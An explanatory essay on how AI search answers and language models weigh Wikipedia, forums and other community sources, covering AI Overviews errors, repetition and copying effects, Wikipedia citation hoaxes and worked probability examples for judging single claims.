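In May 2024, shortly after Google introduced AI Overviews to all US users, someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". The overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media reported that the advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment, which Digital Trends described as clearly a joke.

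The overview presented the joke as cooking advice, although a person reading the thread could have recognised it as a joke from its absurdity and the surrounding conversation. The comment closely matched the search, so a system that selected text mainly for relevance would probably have picked it.

In *AI Overviews*, a statement published soon afterwards, Google accepted that some overviews had been odd or wrong but said many of the shared screenshots were fake. Its head of search, Liz Reid, said Google would limit its use of user-generated content and try to detect nonsensical questions, according to Android Central's *Google's Head of Search says those erroneous AI Overview results will be fixed*. Detecting nonsensical questions wouldn't have prevented the glue answer, because the question was sensible and the answer came from a joke in the source.

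Later data are consistent with a limit on user-generated content. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that sites with little editorial control supplied 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews, compared with 49.9% of those on the first page of ordinary search results. But no comparable figure exists from before May 2024, so the gap may already have existed then.

Google also restricted AI Overviews on news and health, according to The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"*. Any restriction on health now seems very loose. When Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an overview appeared for 96.4% of them.

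### Relevance, named sources and repetition

In 2024, Wan and colleagues tested which web pages most influenced language models' answers when the pages disagreed. A page's relevance to the question had more influence than signs of credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. The models they tested are now old, but a page that closely matches a question can still mislead a newer system. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes how the journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Google repeated the claim a day later. Google's system may have had no other page on the subject to compare.

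Unlike Wan and colleagues, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether it mattered who had published the text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, they showed each of 13 openly available models two tables about an invented person, organisation or other subject. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Since the subjects were invented, the model couldn't have learned the answer in training.

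The researchers then added source labels and measured how the choice changed:

source effect = probability of answer A with labels − probability of answer A without labels

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without labels. If this rises to 58% when a government agency is named as the source of A and a social media user as the source of B, the source effect is 8 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

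Government agencies had the strongest effect, followed by newspapers, with named individuals and social media users last. In 11 of the 13 models, both types of institution had a stronger effect than both types of individual. Among social media users, the models favoured those with more followers, although a large following is weak evidence of whether a particular claim is right.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

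| How the social media claim appeared | Average change from showing it once, from one user |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different users | 34 points |
| Twice, from the same user | 30 points |
| Once, with two users named as its sources | 6 points |

Repeating the claim made every model switch to the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table had little effect, and the models still preferred the government version. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim.

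Other sites often copy community-written text. Many Grokipedia entries, for example, are adapted from Wikipedia. If a search returns a Wikipedia article and two copies of it, any error in the article appears three times in the results the model uses, but the copies add no evidence for the false claim.

Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they further trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. When a government agency and a social media user disagreed, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7. A developer could instead remove duplicate pages before the model sees them, but real copies often differ in wording, which makes them harder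 to find.

The experiment used short tables with equally plausible answers and no step-by-step reasoning. None of the labels was Wikipedia or a question-and-answer site, and the models were all much smaller than today's leading ones. A preference for institutions isn't always desirable, since someone who has fixed a software bug probably knows more about it than a newspaper reporter does.

### When Wikipedia passages contradict each other

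Wikipedia articles sometimes contradict one another or themselves, so a model can find conflicting answers to the same question within Wikipedia. *WikiContradict* (2024) tested how models handled passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as contradictory. An answer counted as fully correct only if it reflected the contradiction instead of picking one side.

In one version of the test, GPT-4 was fully correct in 15% of cases and partly correct in 73.5%. The best of the six models, the much smaller Mistral-7b, was fully correct in 50.6%. Models did worse when they had to infer the contradiction, for example by comparing someone's age in one passage with a birth date in another. Mistral-7b scored 57.8% on explicit contradictions and 38.0% on implicit ones. Llama-3-70b graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences in the scores are unreliable.

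All six models are now well out of date, so the scores don't show how current systems would do. Schuster and colleagues' more recent experiment points to the same weakness in the models they tested. When they added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two conflicting versions. The average probability the models gave this option ranged from 0.2% to 59% when the tables had no source labels, and adding labels usually made little difference.

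The New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald describes a case in which Google's AI Overviews said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. It cited three sources: a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening date, and a travel blog with inexact information. A Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986, so AI Overviews gave the wrong one of Wikipedia's two dates.

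### Are answers based on community pages less accurate?

None of these audits compares the accuracy of answers based on wikis or forums with that of other answers. The closest comparison concerns Facebook and comes from the AI company Oumi, which tested AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times on 4,326 factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Facebook was the second most cited site and Reddit the fourth.

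The overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were accurate and 7% when they were inaccurate. The article doesn't give these figures for Reddit or Wikipedia. If the Facebook percentages describe the February test, only about 390 answers were inaccurate, so the difference could be due to chance. Google may also cite Facebook more often on obscure questions, which would be harder to answer from any source. Google objected that the test contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for.

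Xu and colleagues checked whether cited pages supported the claims in AI Overviews and found that 11.0% of claims lacked proper support. They left out pages from Reddit and other social platforms because they couldn't reliably collect them, so some claims counted as unsupported may have come from a Reddit thread. If the missing pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Neither rate measures whether the sources were accurate.

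Agnoli and colleagues measured the accuracy of the health answers by having an AI model grade them against criteria written by doctors. The grades correlated weakly with the credibility of the answers' sources, positively under one set of credibility criteria (0.10) and negatively under another (−0.05). The researchers had to leave out social media threads that their software couldn't read, so these results provide little evidence about forums.

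They also found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and whether its cited pages supported it. Answers without sources earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and answers with sources earned 39.2%. This may be because the model answered mainly from what it had learned in training and added links afterwards. If so, comparing the accuracy of answers that do and don't cite Reddit would reveal little about the effect of Reddit's text. Researchers would have to ask a model the same questions with and without the community pages and see which answers changed.

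## A procedure for weighting community sources as evidence

A site's average error rate is only a rough guide to whether any one claim on it is correct. A Wikipedia article may be right about how a drug works but a year behind on a safety warning, and an obsolete Stack Overflow answer may have a comment under it that gives the current method. Combining error rates with correction signals can give a better estimate for a single claim. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, and some of its inputs have to be guesses.

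### Seven steps for a single claim

1. Identify the kind of claim: whether readers can easily check it, whether the right answer changes over time, and whether anyone gains from a false one.
2. Take a starting reliability from studies of that topic and site.
3. Lower it for age if the right answer may have changed.
4. Adjust it for correction signals, such as objections, reverts and warning tags.
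5. If other pages agree, find out whether they are independent.
6. Open the cited source if a mistake would be costly.
7. Answer, answer with a qualification, or look elsewhere.

The starting reliability should come from a study that closely matches the claim, because measured reliability varies widely. For example, textbook facts in Wikipedia's drug articles were 99.7% accurate, but only 55% of the Java security answers on Stack Overflow were secure. If no study matches the claim, a broader one can supply the starting figure, but the result is then little better than an informed guess.

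Age matters only for claims that can go out of date:

probability right now = probability right when written × (1 − yearly rate of change)^years

Suppose an answer had a 90% chance of being right five years ago, and 10% of such answers stop working each year (both numbers are invented). Its chance of being right today is 0.90 × 0.90⁵, or 53%. For a date of birth, the yearly rate is zero, so the claim's age makes no difference. The years should run from when somebody last checked the claim, which may be long before the last edit.

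Correction signals then change the odds by Bayes' rule. A probability of 53% is odds of 1.13 to 1. If an objection is eight times as common under wrong answers as under right ones, as in the invented example of deleted replies, it lowers the odds to 0.14 to 1, or a probability of 12%. Signals that overlap, such as a high score and acceptance, shouldn't both count in full. If a developer removed the replies from a copy of a page, their absence shouldn't change the estimate.

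Whether to open the cited source depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If checking would reliably reveal a mistake, it is worthwhile when:

(1 − probability right) × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

If a claim is 95% likely to be true and a mistake would be 10 times as bad as the effort of checking, the expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times that effort, so checking isn't worth it. If a mistake would be 100 times as bad, the expected loss is 5 times the effort, so checking is worth it. Seeing that a claim has a footnote doesn't count as a check, because the cited source may not support the claim.

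An AI system can follow the same rule, except that checking means running another search. If it can't check, it can qualify the answer by giving the date of the source, the software version or the conflicting figures.

### Independent pages and copies

Agreement between pages is strong evidence if each page reached its answer separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three pages make the same yes-or-no claim, each page is right 80% of the time, and the claim was beforehand as likely to be true as false. A page is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true (80%) as if it is false (20%), so each independent page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. Three pages raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

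If two of the pages copied the third, they would have repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent pages would put the chance of an error at 1 in 65 when it is 1 in 5.

Often nobody knows whether a page is a copy. If each of the other two pages had a chance c of having copied the original, each multiplies the odds by:

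(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

| Chance that each of the other pages is a copy | Odds that the claim is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 34 to 1 | 97% |
| 50% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Three independent pages that agree on an exact year are more convincing than three that agree on a yes or no, because separate mistakes would usually produce different years. With ten equally likely wrong years, agreement among three independent pages raises the probability that the year is correct from 80% to 99.98%. If two of the pages are copies of the third, the probability stays at 80%.

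Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Two independent pages of this kind would both give the right year 64% of the time, so agreement on a correct fact is weak evidence of copying. They would give the same wrong year only 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). Odd phrases that appear on both pages are also evidence of copying, like the grammatical error that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia.

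Pages can also share an origin without copying one another. If two forum users both learned a remedy from the same television programme, their posts are one piece of evidence about the remedy. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate origins, which can be much smaller than the number of pages. Language models are at particular risk of overcounting, because repetition influences them even when every copy comes from the same user.

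### Wikipedia errors that became their own sources

Copying from Wikipedia does more harm when its editors later cite the copy. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited the article on the coati, an American mammal, to say it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a private joke. Several British newspapers and a book from a university press repeated the name. Wikipedia's editors then cited one of the newspaper articles as evidence for it, and the name stayed in the coati article until The New Yorker exposed the joke in 2014.

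A hoaxer can create such support deliberately. In February 2012 a student called Alex edited Wikipedia's toaster article to name his friend Alan MacMasters as the inventor, and a year later he created an article about MacMasters. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, Alex kept adding stranger claims, and when the media repeated one, he cited the report in the article. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and in 2018 the Bank of England listed him among the people nominated for the £50 note.

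The article's many references hadn't exposed the hoax. A 15-year-old reader thought the portrait looked edited and said so on Reddit, and Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion in less than 24 hours, according to the BBC.

Honest mistakes can circulate too. In 2009 someone wrote on Wikipedia that Casio had released its F-91W watch in 1991. The correct year was 1989, but the BBC repeated the mistake in 2011, and editors then had trouble removing it because the BBC is usually a reliable source. They restored the correct year only after KSNV, a US television station, covered the error in 2019.

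Copies of an error can even undo its correction. A Wikipedia editor claimed in 2007 that people in northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Wikipedia dropped the claim in 2010, but it returned in 2015, citing a source from 2011. The linguist Ben Zimmer later traced the word to the 2007 edit.

False claims can also spread beyond the web. Skeptical Inquirer's *Creating a monster* (2022) describes how an ecologist tested whether a false Wikipedia article could create reports of a monster. The invented monster, the "Eachy", turned up in books, in tourism literature and on clothing.

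A newspaper that copied Wikipedia would have printed the claim whether or not it was true, so its article isn't evidence for the claim. The most useful check is to compare dates. Wikipedia's edit history shows when the claim first appeared there, and a source from before that date can't have copied it from Wikipedia. The name "Brazilian aardvark" did not appear online before Breves's edit. A later source can still be independent if its author consulted something older, such as a patent or a company's records.

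These cases can't show how common circular sourcing is, because they include only errors that somebody traced. Such errors are harder to trace in a plain-text snapshot, which leaves out the edit history.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

A starting reliability requires a study, but most websites have none. Computer scientists have developed a way to estimate reliability from the sites' own claims. A site is probably accurate if its claims are right, and a claim is probably right if accurate sites make it. An algorithm can begin with a guess about the sites and use each estimate to improve the other. Google researchers give the steps in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015):

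1. Give every site the same accuracy, A, such as 0.8.
2. For each fact, calculate the support for each possible answer. A site that gives an answer multiplies the support for it by n × A ÷ (1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. An answer that no site gives has a support of 1.
3. Divide each answer's support by the total for all the answers to get its probability.
4. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
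5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example, sites A, B and C date three events, each of which has ten possible wrong dates. A and B agree on the first two dates, and C gives a different date for both events. Only A and C date the third event, and they disagree.

At an accuracy of 0.8, each site multiplies the support for its answer by 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 40. A date that A and B share has a support of 1,600 and C's alternative has 40, so the shared date has a probability of 97%. For the third event, A's date and C's tie at 45% each, with the rest spread over the nine other possibilities. C's record on the first two events then breaks the tie:

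| Round | A's date for the third event | C's date for the third event | New accuracy of A | New accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 80% | 17% |
| 2 | 78% | 4% | 93% | 1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.1% | 98% | Under 0.1% |

By the fifth round, the algorithm gives A's date a probability above 99%. That is far too high, because the only evidence in A's favour is two agreements with B. If B copied its dates from A, even those agreements aren't evidence. C could be right about all three events, but the algorithm would still rate it as almost worthless.

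The method assumes that sites are independent, so it can count copies of a claim as separate evidence, just as a reader might. Dong and colleagues note that researchers had ways to detect copying but couldn't yet apply them to billions of web sources.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the algorithm on 2.8 billion facts from the web. Sixteen programs had extracted the facts in a simple form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs made far more mistakes than the websites did, so the researchers also estimated whether each page contained the fact extracted from it.

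In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read the pages and together report each nationality 12 times, so treating every report as a separate source would produce a tie. Once the algorithm identifies the unreliable programs, it can compare the pages, four against two. If each page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong nationalities, the probability of "USA" is 99.5%. AI systems also need to distinguish errors on a page from errors in reading it, because a chatbot that misreads a correct page can make the page look wrong.

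The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They checked 100 randomly chosen sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Popularity was a poor substitute for accuracy in these samples. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

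Forums often scored badly too. One Yahoo Answers page, for example, claimed that the Welsh actor Catherine Zeta-Jones came from New Zealand. But the programs could extract only simple facts like this, so a forum whose users are careless about birthplaces could score badly even if it is excellent on engine repairs.

The algorithm performed better when the researchers set each site's initial accuracy by comparing its facts with Freebase, a collaborative database, instead of starting every site at 0.8. The average squared error in the basic version fell from 0.105 to 0.054. They also used Freebase to decide which facts were true in the test, so part of the gain may come from using the same database twice. A website's answer counted as false if it differed from Freebase's, so the scores partly measured agreement with another community-written source.

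The algorithm can give one website different scores for different kinds of fact, such as dates of birth and places of birth. But it needs enough facts of each kind, and 74% of the pages supplied fewer than five, so the researchers merged small groups with others from the same site. Even a source that got five out of five facts right could have a true accuracy of only about 55%, using a 95% lower limit.

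### Reliability scores in retrieval

Developers have since applied similar ideas to grounding. A search system normally ranks passages by how similar they are to the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies that similarity by a reliability score for the source:

ranking score = similarity × source reliability

In an invented example, a forum post has a similarity of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.6, and a software manual has 0.75 and 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives the post 0.54 and the manual 0.68, so the manual moves ahead of the post. The researchers describe the change as deliberately simple and compare it with ordinary ranking on the same questions.

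The formula can give reliability too much weight. If all the similarities are between 0.75 and 0.90, the best match scores at most 1.2 times as high as the worst on relevance. A reliability of 0.9 instead of 0.6 multiplies the score by 1.5, which is enough to override any difference in relevance. The system could then prefer a trustworthy page that doesn't answer the question. A developer would need to test different weights on real questions, and could consider reliability only when passages are about equally relevant.

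The scores can also change with use. The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) keeps two scores for each source, usefulness and reliability. For each question, it picks sources with a probability proportional to their usefulness, retrieves passages and keeps the best. After writing an answer, it scores the sentences in those passages and updates both scores for their sources.

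This could let a system learn about sources that nobody has studied. But a source with a low usefulness score will seldom be used again, even if its early failures were bad luck. And if the system scores sentences by how closely they resemble its own answer, a wrong answer will raise the score of the page that caused it. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, can protect the scores from tampering but can't make them accurate.

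*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) instead estimates the reliability of each atomic fact, so claims on the same site can receive different scores. It combines evidence from several sources in a vote that takes contradictions into account. Copies remain a problem, because two search engines can each find a different copy of the same mistake.

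None of the three papers offers evidence that its method would reduce errors from Wikipedia, Stack Overflow or forums in particular. A useful test would include known hoaxes, obsolete answers and copies of both, and count how often each system repeated them.

### One rating per site or one per claim

Wikipedia's editors rate the sources they argue about most often in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. Their ratings include "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable". In a 2025 copy of the list, Urban Dictionary is rated generally unreliable because it consists solely of user-generated content. Under Wikipedia's guidance on user-written sources, as copied on Capipedia, another wiki, editors usually can't cite other wikis, internet forums or reader-edited databases such as IMDb.

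By that standard, Wikipedia would be unreliable too. The rule makes more sense as a way to choose references for an encyclopedia than as an estimate of how often a site is wrong. An encyclopedia that cited wikis and forums would be more likely to cite copies of its own articles.

Fixed ratings are simple, anyone can look them up, and they still work after a developer has stripped away votes and edit histories. They are also hard to manipulate, because a hoaxer who can write fluently, add footnotes and ask friends for upvotes will still struggle to change a rating that many editors have debated. Ratings based on individual claims are easier to manipulate, because a site could publish thousands of obvious truths to earn a high score and then add a few falsehoods. Something similar happened by accident in Google's data, where 12 of the 100 high-scoring sites that the researchers examined had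 too few nontrivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for instance, might score well for repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi.

The main weakness of a fixed rating is that it ignores differences within a site. Suppose two-thirds of a site's answers are about everyday commands and are right 95% of the time, and the rest are about security and are right half the time. The site is right 80% of the time overall. A rating of 80% is too low for the answers about commands and much too high for those about security.

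A good rating can also keep a mistake in place, as the BBC's reputation did in the case of the Casio watch. Ratings go out of date too. The editors last discussed Ballotpedia, a site about American politics, in 2016 and reached no consensus. It was once an open wiki, but its own staff now write every article, according to the site.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list advises editors to consider context. A normally poor source may be acceptable for routine facts about its own author, and a normally reliable one may be unreliable on technical subjects outside its expertise. The list covers only sources that editors have repeatedly discussed, so a site's absence from it is very weak evidence about the site's reliability.

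A site's fixed rating works best as a starting estimate when no closer study exists. Evidence about the kind of claim, its age and readers' objections can then raise or lower that estimate. If a page has lost all of that evidence, the site's rating may be the best guide left.

### A historical date

Suppose a Wikipedia article dates a lighthouse to 1871. The correct year doesn't change, so the article's age doesn't lower the estimated probability that the date is right. No study gives an error rate for historical dates on Wikipedia. The low overall contradiction rate suggests a high starting value, but dates and other numbers account for many of the contradictions that researchers found. A starting value of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, is a reasonable guess.

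The article's editors disagree over whether the year should be 1817. Suppose such disputes affect 20% of wrong dates and 1% of right ones (invented rates). The odds that the date is right then fall from 19 to 1 to 19 × (0.01 ÷ 0.20), or 0.95 to 1, a probability of 49%. Someone with only the plain text would still put it at 95%.

If two tourist sites also give 1871 in nearly the same words as Wikipedia, they add little evidence. The local newspaper in the footnote could settle the matter if it reported the opening at the time. A newspaper article from 2015 would be much weaker, because its writer may have looked up the year on Wikipedia.

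The year 1871 might be good enough for a pub quiz. In a history of the lighthouse, or in a chatbot's answer to someone writing one, it would be better to give both years and mention the dispute until someone has checked the newspaper and the parish record.

### A drug dose

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the closest match is a forum reply with an exact dose. The right dose may depend on the child's age and weight, the product's strength and any other medicines the child takes. The reply may accurately report what a doctor prescribed for a different child.

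The forum studies didn't measure the accuracy of doses separately. On the board for people with defibrillators, 24% of the medical advice was inappropriate for most patients, so a starting reliability of about 75% seems high for something as specific as a dose. Wikipedia isn't an obvious alternative, because its guidelines discourage including doses in medical articles.

Even strong agreement wouldn't be enough. If three independent pages, each right 80% of the time, gave the same dose, there would still be a 1.5% chance that it was wrong. If a wrong dose were 1,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of reading the leaflet in the packet (an invented ratio), the expected harm from skipping the leaflet would be about 15 times that inconvenience. The parent should check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. A chatbot should look for the official product information and, if it can't find any, decline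 to give a number.

Community pages can still help with safer parts of the question. Wikipedia is a good source for the drug's class and other names, because it is highly accurate on textbook facts.

### A software command

Suppose someone finds an installation command in a Stack Overflow answer from 2016. A command is often easy to test, unlike a drug dose, but it can go out of date. If 85% of such answers were right when posted, and 5% of those still working stopped working each year (both figures are invented), the probability that an answer still worked after ten years would be 0.85 × 0.95¹⁰, or 51%.

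Comments may improve that estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that comments calling an answer obsolete are usually right, so such a comment is a good reason to look for a newer method. If no comment calls the answer obsolete, that is only weak evidence that the command still works.

Testing the command is much more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of correct commands and 5% of wrong ones would succeed in a disposable copy of the system. If this command succeeds there, the odds that it is correct rise from 1.04:1 to about 20:1, a probability of about 95%. That is probably enough for a harmless installation that anyone can undo. An AI system that can run code should run the test before it answers.

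Running a command successfully shows almost nothing about whether it is secure. If the command turns off certificate checks, for example, a successful run is no reason to think it is safe. The user or the AI system should consult the software's current security documentation, even if the answer has hundreds of votes.
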